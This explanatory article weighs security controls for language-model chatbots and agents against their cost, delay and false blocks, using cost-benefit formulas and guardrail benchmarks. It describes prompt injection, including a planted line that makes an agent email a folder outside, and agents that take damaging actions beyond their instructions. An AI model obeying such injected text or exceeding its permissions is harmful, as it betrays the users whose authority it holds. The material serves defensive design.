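# Choosing security controls for language models: latency, cost, data sensitivity and autonomy

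## Security controls for language models and what they cost

A security control for a language model is any technical or organisational measure that reduces the chance or the size of harm from a model in use. The best-known kind is the filter, a program that inspects text and blocks some of it. Other controls limit the files and systems that a model can reach, hold an action until a person approves it, or keep data on an organisation's own machines. Every control has drawbacks. It may add delay, use computing or staff time, turn away legitimate requests or prevent the model from doing useful work. The importance of these drawbacks differs greatly between a shop's chatbot and a program that changes live software, so organisations that deploy language models have reason to choose different controls.

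### Chat models and agents

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and generates text in reply. In its simplest use, a chat application passes a user's message to the model, shows the answer and takes no further action. According to *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), damage from a compromised exchange stays within that exchange and does not spread to other users or systems.

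Many real chatbots first look up documents in a database and add them to the user's message, a technique called retrieval. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of attacks and defences, also distinguishes applications in which ordinary software writes the prompt, such as a marketplace that summarises customer reviews. The important difference for security is who controls the input. The user of a pure chatbot controls everything the model receives, but strangers may control part of the input once it includes reviews, web pages or retrieved documents.

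An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. At each step the model requests an action, such as running a command, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the output to the model for the next step. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that an agent holds delegated authority, so a bad output can become an email, a payment or a change to a database. They add that an agent carries memories and unfinished plans from one step to the next, and that it reads pages, tickets and code that may contain text aimed at the agent rather than at a human reader. NIST, the US standards agency, is drafting separate sets of controls for assistants, single agents and groups of agents.

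### What can go wrong

The most obvious failure is a data leak, such as when confidential material that a user pastes into a prompt appears elsewhere, or when retrieval fetches a document the user isn't allowed to see. Data can leak from the model's training data, its current input, the document store, the logs or an agent's memory, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that each place needs its own protection. For example, strict access rules on the document store don't protect a password that a developer wrote into the system prompt.

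A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce text its maker trained it to withhold. The attacker is normally the user. In the kind of prompt injection that matters most for agents, a third party hides instructions in content the model will read, to divert it from the user's task. (Some definitions also include instructions that users type themselves.) Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, and the document contains a line telling the agent to email the whole folder to an outside address. The agent is able to do this because it has the employee's permission to read the folder and send mail. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, because the attacker uses authority that the agent holds on someone else's behalf.

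Agents can also exceed their instructions when no attacker is present. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, attributes damaging actions to tools that do too much, permissions that are too broad, or too much freedom to act alone. A badly written request or a weak model can trigger these actions.

It is clearer how much practitioners worry about each of these problems than how often they happen. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in OWASP's 2026 ranking, although it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts are also consistent with practitioners overrating the threat. For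 leaks of sensitive information, practitioners' votes and incident counts agree closely.

### The families of control and where they sit

Security controls act at different stages of a request. The user's text may first pass through redaction, which removes or replaces details such as names and account numbers, and then through an input filter. An output filter may inspect the model's answer before the user sees it. Filters range from word lists to classifiers (small models trained to sort text) to a second large model acting as judge. Some systems arrange filters in a cascade, where a cheap one checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one.

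An agent's path is longer because the model's output may be a tool call, which a separate program can inspect before it runs. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* describes a gateway that examines calls down to their individual parameters, so a rule could allow payments but block any above a fixed sum. Behind the gateway, permissions determine what the agent can read, change or send. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and privileges the running code can use.

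Human approval is usually a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes the default permissions of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Reading a file needs no approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can last for the project. CodeBuddy can prompt the user again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, for example because it also writes an unexpected file.

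With private hosting, an organisation runs the model on its own premises or on a reserved cloud instance, so that fewer outsiders handle the data. Moia and colleagues note that isolated instances can be safer than shared ones but cost more. Redaction also reduces exposure, by withholding sensitive details from the model. In IMDA's collection of cases, a payroll agent built by the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 works with opaque employee identifiers while salaries and bank details stay inside a protected hardware environment. The agent never receives those details, so an attacker who fools it cannot extract them.

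Logging records what the model and its tools did so that people or programs can review it later. It doesn't stop actions as they happen, so it suits reversible ones. Dayos, a software company that IMDA also describes, lets an agent resolve password resets and similar requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. These requests make up 60% of its tickets, and all the actions involved are reversible.

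| Control | Place in the path | Does the user wait? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Before text reaches the model | Yes, usually briefly | Detail missing from answers |
| Input filter | Before or alongside the model | Yes, unless it runs alongside | Computing, false blocks |
| Output filter | Between model and user | Yes, for the whole answer or for each piece | Computing, false blocks |
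| Check on tool calls | Between model and tool | Yes, at every call, though fixed rules are fast | Writing rules, blocked actions |
| Limits on permissions | At the tool, file system or database | Hardly at all | Work the agent cannot do |
| Sandbox | Around running code | Mostly at start-up | Set-up, missing files and networks |
| Human approval | Before chosen actions | Yes, from seconds to hours | Staff time, stalled work |
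| Private hosting | Under the whole system | Depends on the hardware | Hardware, staff, narrower choice of models |
| Logging and later review | During and after the action | No, if the system writes logs in the background | Storage, reviewers, a new store of sensitive data |

Much of the delay from filters depends on how the service runs them. An input filter that runs at the same time as the model adds no delay if it finishes before the first words appear. Output filtering involves a harder choice because chat services usually show an answer word by word. The service can hold back the full text until the check is complete, or check it in pieces and accept that a user may read the beginning of an answer before the filter cuts it off.

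The controls in the table also differ in how predictable they are. Permissions, sandboxes and fixed rules on tool calls are deterministic, so the same action always gets the same verdict, however a prompt is worded. Classifiers and instructions in the prompt are probabilistic and will sometimes fail. AWS, IMDA and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang all recommend deterministic controls first, wherever a fixed rule can express what an organisation wants to prevent. AWS sells such infrastructure, but the reasoning does not depend on its products. If an attacker can fool the model, a safeguard that relies on the model's judgement can fail too. OWASP (2026) starts from the same assumption in announcing its latest ranking, and urges enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

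Fixed rules can't prevent every failure. Harmful content takes too many forms for rules to list, so IMDA accepts model-based filters for it. A rule can limit which customers an agent may write to, but the agent can still send one of them the wrong letter.

### How to measure a control

Latency is the time between a request and its response. For a chat service, the delay before the first words appear often matters more than the time to finish the response. Engineers state latency in percentiles because averages hide slow requests. If the 50th percentile is 0.4 seconds and the 99th is 3 seconds, half of all requests finish within 0.4 seconds and one in a hundred takes longer than 3 seconds. A latency budget is the longest delay acceptable for a particular use, for example "95% of answers must begin within one second". Compute overhead is the extra computation that a control requires, as a share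 of what the system uses without it.

Two error rates describe a filter or any other check that gives a verdict:

- false block rate = legitimate requests blocked ÷ all legitimate requests
- miss rate = harmful requests let through ÷ all harmful requests

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which the filter blocks a request. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Harmful requests are usually rare, so even a low false block rate can mean that most blocked requests are legitimate. For example, suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its filter has a 1% false block rate and a 10% miss rate. The filter stops 90 harmful requests and misses 10. It also blocks 999 legitimate requests, which make up about 92% of all the requests it blocks.

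For agents, small error rates and delays add up over a task. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions and the errors are independent, a task of 50 legitimate actions has a 39% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>). A check that takes 0.2 seconds is barely noticeable in one chat reply but adds 10 seconds over 50 consecutive actions.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. It differs from the miss rate because an attack can get past a filter and still fail if the model ignores it or the agent lacks the necessary permission. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a jailbreak that produces unsafe text is not equivalent to an agent sending an unauthorised email, though a test may count each as one success. Task success, which many researchers call utility, is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes.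 Reports should include it with every attack success rate, because a system that refuses all tasks has an attack success rate of zero.

### Autonomy and permissions

Permissions determine what an agent can reach, and autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a human confirming each step. People often call an agent "powerful" without saying which they mean. AWS, which calls permissions "agency", illustrates its matrix of agent types with an agent that arranges meetings. The first version can only read calendars and suggest a time. The second has more permissions because it can also send the invitation, but it asks the user first. The third has the same permissions as the second but more autonomy, because it books the best slot without asking.

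Permissions and autonomy are limited by different controls. Removing write access to the calendar limits permissions, so the model can't change the calendar however badly it behaves. Permission prompts limit autonomy, but their effectiveness depends on the person answering them. AWS warns that people approve reflexively when they must confirm every action, and suggests requiring approval only for actions with serious consequences.

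### Five factors that decide the choice

The first factor is data sensitivity, or more broadly workload sensitivity, meaning how much harm would follow if the data or systems a deployment touches were exposed, altered or lost. Sensitivity can also make a control riskier or harder to run, since sending patient notes to an outside filtering service discloses them, and detailed logs of sensitive conversations need protection too.

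Autonomy also affects expected loss. IMDA lists it among the factors that make a failure more likely, and lists access to sensitive data and the reversibility of actions among those that make a failure worse. The distinction is useful, but autonomy can also make a failure worse, because an agent working at machine speed can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Human approval has a greater drawback when an organisation uses an agent so that nobody has to watch it, because every permission prompt takes away part of that benefit.

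Latency budget and cost tolerance determine how much delay and expense an operator can accept from a control. A half-second delay may drive away a customer in a live chat but make no difference in an overnight job. Using a second large model to check every answer may double the cost of running a free chatbot, but that expense may be negligible for a task that saves an engineer a day. Up to a point, an operator can weigh the delay and expense against the loss that a control prevents. Beyond that point, the two factors rule out some controls entirely. For example, a human reviewer can't approve answers within a two-second latency budget.

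Regulation mostly removes options from the start. If a rule forbids sending patient data out of the country, a filtering service abroad cannot be used for that data, however accurate or cheap it is. Other rules make a control compulsory, such as keeping records or having a person make the final decision. Fines, where they apply, also increase the possible loss.

### Three example deployments

A public product-information chatbot answers anyone's questions about a company's goods, using documents the company has already published. It has no tools, so it has almost no autonomy or permissions, and it has little to leak. The remaining risks are jailbreaks that produce embarrassing or harmful text, and abusers who run up the computing bill. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give tool-free public chatbots a medium priority, and would start with rate limits, safety filters, well-calibrated refusals and monitoring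 for abuse. Traffic is heavy and visitors are impatient, so false blocks and delay do more harm here than almost any single bad answer could.

The second deployment is a hospital tool that summarises patient records for clinicians. It has read-only access, and a clinician sees each summary before acting on it, so its permissions are narrow and its autonomy is low. The main concerns are data sensitivity and regulation. For assistants over private documents, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend applying access control before retrieval, so that the search excludes records the clinician isn't allowed to open. Referral letters and forms from outside the hospital can still contain prompt injections. An ordinary content filter may cause harm, because clinical notes often mention overdoses, injuries and self-harm, and a summary that omits them without warning is dangerous. A delay of a few seconds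 is tolerable, and a hospital that prepares summaries overnight can allow much more.

The third is a coding agent that holds production credentials, the passwords and keys to the live system that customers use. It reads code comments, issue reports and build logs, all of which can contain injected instructions, and a single command may delete data or take the service down. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would start with a sandbox, minimal permissions, approval of commands and a policy on which repositories to trust. In the IMDA framework, Tencent similarly advises that relaxed settings may suit a prototype without production credentials, while access to secrets or live infrastructure calls for stricter approval. Tasks last minutes or hours, so an extra second per action hardly matters, but a permission prompt left unanswered overnight stops the work until morning. Dayos goes further and bars its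 agent from production deployments and security changes. Taking away a coding agent's production credentials would likewise prevent much of the possible loss, but the agent could no longer do the live deployments and repairs for which its owner supplied them.

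## Models of when a control is worth its cost

A security control is worth having if it reduces expected loss by more than it costs. Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do. Economists have long applied this comparison to ordinary computer security. For language models, the comparison must also include the delay a control adds and the legitimate work it blocks.

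### The expected-loss rule

Consider one action by an agent, or one request to a chatbot. Without the control, it causes harm with probability p<sub>0</sub>, and the harm costs L on average, so the expected loss is p<sub>0</sub>L. The control lowers the probability to p<sub>1</sub>, but the operator now has other costs. The check costs c in computing or staff time. It delays the action by t seconds, and each second costs v. It also blocks a share f of legitimate actions, and each false block costs F, for example the time someone needs to notice the block and restart the work. (Harmful actions are so rare that f can stand for a share of all actions.) The control pays if p<sub>1</sub>L + c + vt + fF is less than p<sub>0</sub>L, or equivalently if

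(p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)L > c + vt + fF

*Parallax* (2026), a design that separates an agent's reasoning from its power to act, lists similar costs: delay, false blocks and engineering complexity. Engineering is mostly a one-off expense, so to include it in c, divide it by the number of actions the control will check. A set-up cost of $50,000 adds half a cent per action over ten million actions, but 50 cents over 100,000. *Parallax* treats the false block rate as the most important figure in practice, because users who are often blocked have a motive to switch the control off. If they switch it off for half their work, it prevents roughly half as much harm.

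The factors affect different terms in the rule. Data sensitivity mainly raises L, though it can also raise c by forcing the operator to run the filter on its own machines. Autonomy raises p<sub>0</sub> and can raise L. It also lowers v, because a short delay matters little in an unattended job, and raises F, because a false block may go unnoticed for hours. Cost tolerance limits the right-hand side as a whole. The latency budget sets a maximum for t, and below that maximum v measures how much each second matters.

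Regulation removes options before the rule applies. Adding the expected fine to L instead would make compliance optional whenever it cost more than it saved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also treats legal duties as fixed limits on the choice. Where the law requires a human decision, the agent's autonomy is zero, whatever human review costs. The saving that the operator gives up by complying, which economists call a shadow price, is useful for budgeting but has no bearing on whether to comply.

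### A worked example

Suppose a second model checks every action taken by the coding agent with production credentials. In this illustration, each check costs 1 cent and takes half a second, and each second of delay costs 1 cent ($36 an hour). The check wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions, and each wrongful block costs $1. The total cost per action is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 cents.

If 1 action in 100,000 is harmful and the check catches 83% of those, p<sub>0</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> is 0.0000083. Dividing $0.019 by this gives about $2,300. The check pays if the average harmful action costs more than that, which seems likely for an agent that can delete a live database. The operator only needs to judge whether L exceeds $2,300, not estimate it precisely.

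| Change to the example | Cost per action | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 cents | $2,300 |
| Nobody is waiting (v = 0) | 1.4 cents | $1,700 |
| Check takes 7.5 seconds | 8.9 cents | $10,700 |
| False block rate is 5% | 6.5 cents | $7,800 |
| A false block costs $20 | 9.5 cents | $11,400 |
| Check catches only 40% of harmful actions | 1.9 cents | $4,750 |
| 1 action in 1,000 is harmful | 1.9 cents | $23 |
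| 1 action in 1,000,000 is harmful | 1.9 cents | $23,000 |

The frequency of harmful actions matters most, and operators know least about it. The other inputs are easier to measure and vary widely between controls. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a check that makes 3.6 model calls on average. It costs about 1.1 cents per case on commercial models, close to the figure in the example, but takes 7.5 seconds on a small model run locally. The command checker in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of model calls and takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds. It looks for invalid commands rather than attacks, so it would prevent only some kinds of harm. But a check that fast, with no false blocks and negligible running cost, would break even at about $26 if it caught one harmful action in ten.

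False block rates vary even more. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters on agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. On safe tasks, a filter that checked the agent's perception stage raised false alarms 2.7% of the time, and one that checked its plans, 26.8%. The agent completed 62% of the tasks without a filter, 59% with the first filter and 45% with the second.

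A measured false-alarm rate of zero can also be misleading. The small filter in *AgentRedBench* (2026) adds a median of 39 milliseconds per tool response and flagged none of 110 realistic harmless responses. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. In the coding example, the break-even loss is $47 at a rate of zero and $3,300 at 2.7%, excluding the filter's small computing cost. Testing the filter on a few hundred more harmless actions would tell these cases apart.

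The same reasoning sets the threshold for a filter that scores actions. Suppose an action with a given score has probability r of being harmful. Blocking it prevents an expected loss of rL and causes an expected cost of (1 − r)F, so the filter should block when r exceeds F/(F + L). With F at $1 and L at $2,300, it should block any action with more than about a 0.04% chance of being harmful. A well-set filter can therefore block mostly legitimate actions. For a public chatbot, where a bad answer might cost $20 and a lost customer $5, the threshold would be 20%.

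### Several checks and many actions

Operators often stack filters, any one of which can block a request. If the filters' errors are independent and filter i has a false block rate of f<sub>i</sub>, the combined false block rate is 1 − (1 − f<sub>1</sub>)(1 − f<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − f<sub>k</sub>). Five filters that each wrongly block 2% of requests will together wrongly block 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> = 9.6%.

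The same formula applies to repeated actions. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, the check in the coding example has a 1 − 0.996<sup>200</sup> = 55% chance of wrongly interrupting a run of 200 actions at least once, and a delay of 100 milliseconds per action adds 20 seconds to the run. A run has 0.8 false blocks on average, which cost only $0.80 at $1 each. But if a single block ruins the run, F has to include the value of the lost work.

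Stacking controls is attractive because their miss rates multiply too. Darapaneni and colleagues give an example with assumed detection rates, in which a model refuses 60% of injections typed by the user, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. Together they let through 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%. For instructions hidden in a retrieved document, the same three layers let 42% through, because the input filter inspects only what the user typed. That share drops to 4.2% when a separate model without permissions reads the untrusted text and passes on only a structured summary. Requests for documents that the user has no right to see pass all three layers every time, and only access control on the documents stops them. An extra filter therefore helps little unless it can detect the attack. In the example, the input and output filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

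Checks can run in series or in parallel. In series, the delays add up, but the system can stop at the first rejection and skip the remaining checks. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that stopping early leaves the probability of acceptance unchanged, so it doesn't reduce false blocks. Stopping early also saves little on ordinary traffic, since most legitimate actions pass every check. With five filters that each wrongly block 2% of legitimate actions, a legitimate action goes through 4.8 checks on average instead of 5.

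When filters run in parallel, the operator still pays for every check, but the added delay is only that of the slowest filter. Filters that take 100, 200 and 400 milliseconds add 700 milliseconds in series and 400 in parallel. The slowest responses improve less than the average, because any one filter can delay the request. If each of five filters independently takes more than a second 1% of the time, 4.9% of requests are delayed by more than a second.

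*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) models the total delay of a filtered chat as the sum of the times taken by the input filter, the model and the output filter, plus two network trips. Running the input filter alongside the model saves the filter's delay but wastes some computing when the filter blocks a request. A check on an irreversible action has to finish before the action begins, so the two can't run in parallel.

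A cascade makes checking cheaper. If its first check costs c<sub>1</sub> and passes on a share q of the traffic to an expensive check that costs c<sub>2</sub>, the average cost is

c<sub>1</sub> + qc<sub>2</sub>

This is less than the cost of running the expensive check on everything whenever c<sub>1</sub> < (1 − q)c<sub>2</sub>. The average delay is likewise t<sub>1</sub> + qt<sub>2</sub>, but suspicious cases wait for both checks. If q is 5%, the median request hardly slows down, but the 99th-percentile latency includes the delay from both checks.

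Suppose the coding agent's operator puts a first stage in front of the existing check. It costs 0.01 cents per action, takes 5 milliseconds and forwards 5% of actions to the existing check, including 95% of the harmful ones. Average costs per action are now 0.06 cents for computing and 0.03 cents for delay. The total, including false blocks, is at most 0.49 cents, which assumes that every action the second stage would wrongly block still reaches it. The two stages together catch 95% × 83% = 79% of harmful actions, and the break-even loss falls from $2,300 to about $620. A cheaper model in the second stage would barely help, because false blocks now make up four-fifths of the total cost.

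In a cascade, the second stage never checks an attack that the first stage misses, so the first stage should flag anything even slightly suspicious. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in dividing an agent's rules between plain code, which costs almost nothing to run, and a paid model acting as judge. When a single language model decided which rules code could check, the permissive models were wrong about up to 11% of the rules they assigned to code. The most cautious assigned only 22–26% of the rules to code, leaving the rest to the judge.

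### How much to spend in total

The rule so far applies to a control with a fixed price, but some spending, such as hours of review or testing, is adjustable. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a model of how much a firm should spend in that case, which is still the standard starting point.

In the model, an attack succeeds with probability s<sub>0</sub> if the firm spends nothing extra and with probability s(z) if it spends z dollars. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The net benefit is [s<sub>0</sub> − s(z)]L − z, which is the expected-loss rule without the terms for delay and false blocks. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss.

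Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar helps less than the one before and that no finite sum removes the risk completely. For two families of functions s(z), they prove that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss s<sub>0</sub>L. The second family, s(z) = s<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−kz</sup>, shows where the 1/e limit comes from. Here k measures how effective the spending is. Setting the benefit of the last dollar equal to one dollar gives z = ln(x)/k, where x = ks<sub>0</sub>L. Dividing z by the expected loss gives ln(x)/x, which has a maximum of 1/e at x = e.

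The best spending is often well below the ceiling. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a firm with L of $400,000 and a 50% chance that an attack succeeds should spend $41,421, about 21% of its expected loss. They also find that a firm shouldn't always spend the most on its most vulnerable information. In the second family, k shrinks as s<sub>0</sub> approaches 1, so spending achieves little when an attack is almost certain to succeed. In one case the firm should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 10% or above about 70%. An agent that any hidden instruction can fool may be too vulnerable for spending to be worthwhile. The model doesn't include the option of removing some of the agent's permissions, which would reduce the loss itself.

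The 37% ceiling does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a function that meets all the original assumptions but justifies spending close to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing a smoothness condition, he got arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, a firm should spend $90,000 to eliminate an expected loss of $100,000 if spending half as much would remove only about half the loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article on the model, reports that mathematicians have extended the ceiling to a much wider class of functions, but acknowledges that it can fail outside that class.

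Darapaneni and colleagues apply the ceiling to agents and conclude that the budget for controlling an agent's actions shouldn't exceed a third of the expected harm. This limit is too strict because many controls for language models, such as private hosting, are all-or-nothing. At its break-even point, the check in the coding example costs 83% of the expected loss and prevents the same share. Spending more than 37% of the expected loss is a good reason to look for a cheaper control, but it doesn't prove that the present one is wasteful.

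### The price of human checking

People are usually the most expensive part of a control. An analyst who costs $59 an hour and takes 30 seconds to approve an action adds about 50 cents to the cost of that action. With the coding agent's other figures, and ignoring delay and false blocks, requiring approval for every action would break even if each harmful action caused about $60,000 in losses. If the operator can identify a group of actions in which 1 in 100 is harmful, requiring approval for only that group would break even at $60 in losses per harmful action.

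Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for how much to review. Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c<sub>r</sub> the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β how far errors spread through later unreviewed actions. The cost per action is c<sub>r</sub>(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa). If errors don't spread, the operator should review everything when h exceeds c<sub>r</sub> and nothing when it doesn't. If they do spread, the best value of a can lie between 0 and 1, at (c<sub>r</sub> − h)/(2βh). With β at 1.5 and harm at 30% of the review cost, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. If harm rises to 80% of the review cost, that share falls to 8%.

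The book acknowledges that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error, however many requests they face, which is doubtful given AWS's warning about reflexive approval. It is more useful for showing that the best setting depends on the type of action, so one setting is rarely best for a whole agent.

*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models the time spent checking in more detail, for security operations centres, the teams that investigate an organisation's security alerts. An analyst uses a language model whose output is correct with probability E. When the output is correct, the task takes a fraction η of the usual time, including the time to check the output. When it is wrong, the analyst redoes the task, which takes the usual time plus a further fraction β. The average time per task, relative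 to working without the language model, is Eη + (1 − E)(1 + β).

The central case sets both η and β at 0.75. A model that is right 92% of the time reduces the work to 83% of the original, while one that is right 58% of the time increases it to 117%. If errors are instantly recognisable (β = 0), the better model reduces the work to 77%. If the analyst also has nothing to do in correct cases (η = 0), the work falls to 8%.

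This explains the main finding of the simulations, which also include computing costs and uncertainty. When uncertainty is low and analysts check the output, the most accurate models justify set-up costs of only about 10% of the baseline operating cost. Eliminating the penalty for errors raises this to 20%, and full autonomy raises it to 80–90%. The price of the model hardly matters if the centre pays per use. Self-hosting rarely saves money at typical alert volumes, because the rented processors cost more than the analysts' time they save.

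Full autonomy also removes the person who would have caught a serious error. Casoria and colleagues put the average cost of a US breach at $10.22 million and calculate that full autonomy saves money overall only if it causes less than about one breach every seven years. Their inputs imply savings of roughly $4,000 a day, so one breach cancels about seven years of savings.

This model partly builds in the advantage of autonomy, because it sets the analyst's time on correct answers to zero in the autonomous case. The accuracy figures come mainly from multiple-choice tests, many taken by now-obsolete models, and the time per alert is based on the authors' experience. The conclusion that most configurations lose money may therefore be out of date. The comparison between levers is more reliable, because it follows from the formula for any accurate model whose output takes people a long time to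 check.

### Where the models break down

All these calculations treat the probability of harm as fixed, but attackers respond to controls. If a filter stops 83% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers who learn from each refusal will do better. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to a Gordon-Loeb-type model. The defender's best spending can then be as high as the entire potential loss, and the original model's spending levels are too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. Adaptation can also favour the defender, if a control makes attacks so laborious that some attackers give up. A catch rate measured on a fixed set of old attacks is therefore a poor estimate of p<sub>1</sub> against a determined opponent, though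 it is a better guide to accidents, which don't adapt.

The assumption that filters err independently is also weak. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that filters built from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, as do filters that handle the same language badly. They give no measurements, but the effect could be large. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks jointly miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they always fail together. In the second case, the extra filter adds cost without stopping more attacks. Correlation reduces false blocks, however. Five filters that each wrongly block 2% of requests together block 9.6% if they err independently, but only 2% if they all block the same ones. The operator has to measure the combined system, since its error rates can't be worked out from those of the individual filters alone.

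The average loss L can also be misleading, because a few very large losses may account for most of it. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful actions cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $10,100, well above the coding agent's break-even point of $2,300. But a team that has seen 50 incidents has a 61% chance of having seen only $100 losses. Such a team would estimate L at $100 and wrongly conclude that the check is a waste of money. The overall catch rate can mislead in a similar way, because a check that stops 83% of harmful actions may still miss the $1 million one. Operators should therefore estimate catch rates separately for the most damaging actions.

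Even a correct average is a poor guide if one loss could bankrupt the organisation. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because their model assumes a firm that cares only about averages, while a real firm would pay extra to avoid ruin. Because of this weakness in averages, Casoria and colleagues also report the loss in the worst tenth of simulated outcomes, though a one-in-a-thousand disaster would not show up there. For losses of that size, an operator can set the largest loss it is willing to bear and restrict the agent's permissions so that no single action can exceed it. Setting that limit doesn't require an estimate of p<sub>0</sub>, which is likely to be little better than a guess for rare disasters.

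## Benchmarks of filters that screen text

An operator needs a filter's detection rate, false block rate and delay to apply the expected-loss rule to it. Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of inputs, each labeled "harmful" or "harmless". Researchers run the inputs through one or more filters and compare the verdicts with the labels. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that a filter flags, or one minus the miss rate. Researchers also time each verdict and may count its tokens, the word fragments that language models process and providers charge for.

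### Why the choice of test inputs matters

A test of a filter needs harmless inputs as well as harmful ones. *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (Shahin and Alsmadi, 2026) tested five versions of Llama Guard, a family of language models that Meta trained as filters, on 100 attack prompts. Detection rates ranged from 7% to 76%. But the test contained no harmless prompts, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the results don't show whether the best filter is accurate or flags almost any input.

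Some of the harmless inputs in a benchmark should be hard to tell from attacks. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, tested two small filters for prompt injection. On a mixed set of 524 prompts, they wrongly flagged 11% and 5% of the harmless ones. On 2,386 security documents that quote or discuss attacks, the rates rose to 52% and 21%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports a test of a filter called LLM Guard in which the harmless prompts used the language of attacks. When its threshold was set to wrongly block only 1% of those prompts, the filter detected no attacks.

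Comparing filters at their default thresholds can also be misleading. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), two models both detected about 83% of attacks at their default thresholds. With thresholds set for a 1% false block rate, one detected 87% and the other at least 96%.

Summary scores can hide false blocks. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) compared 22 filter set-ups using the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. They work for Enkrypt AI, which makes two of the filters. Several of their test sets appear to contain only harmless prompts. On such a set, a filter that lets through a share r of the prompts has an F1 score of 2r/(1 + r). GPT-4o scored 0.87 on one set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 23%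 of them. Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 0.11 on role-playing prompts, which implies a false block rate of about 94%. Microsoft's Azure filter had perfect scores on three harmless sets, but scored only 0.01 on one set of attacks.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that more security always reduces usability or speed, but their results support this only for the best filters. Enkrypt AI's service did better than a competitor's, Guardrails AI, on every attack set and every harmless set, and it was faster. Although Enkrypt AI was testing its own product, a buyer still shouldn't assume that a filter that blocks a lot of harmless text must be good at stopping attacks.

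### How much delay each kind of filter adds

Pattern matching compares text with a list of suspicious phrases. Corll's 75 hand-written patterns took less than a millisecond but detected only 14% of attacks. A linear classifier, which adds up weights for short sequences of characters, took a median of 0.13 milliseconds and detected 96%. Prompt Guard 2, a small neural network from Meta, took 49 milliseconds at the median and 324 at the 95th percentile, and detected 44%. Corll trained the linear classifier on the same types of attack as in the test but used Prompt Guard 2 unmodified, so the detection rates favour the linear classifier and are less informative than the difference in speed.

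General-purpose language models take longer, especially if the operator asks them to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Kumar and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models. On a set of jailbreaks, GPT-4o scored 0.82 with a simple prompt, 0.91 with detailed definitions of each kind of harm, and 0.90 with definitions and reasoning. Its average delays with these prompts, across all the attack sets, were 1.0, 1.5 and 4.8 seconds. Compared with the detailed prompt, reasoning also lowered the jailbreak scores of two of the other three models, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on very long prompts from 0.57 to 0.77. Clearer definitions are therefore worth trying before reasoning, although these models are several generations old and the comparison is easy to repeat on a current one.

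Delay also depends on how an operator runs the filter. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), the same small filter had a median delay of 33 milliseconds under one serving configuration and 14 under another. The ranges below are therefore only a rough guide. The first two rows are medians, the third mixes medians and averages, and the rest are averages.

| Kind of filter | Delay per check | Source |
|---|---|---|
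| Pattern matching | Under 1 ms | Corll |
| Linear classifier | 0.13 ms | Corll |
| Small neural filter | 14–76 ms | Corll; *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*; Kuamr and colleagues |
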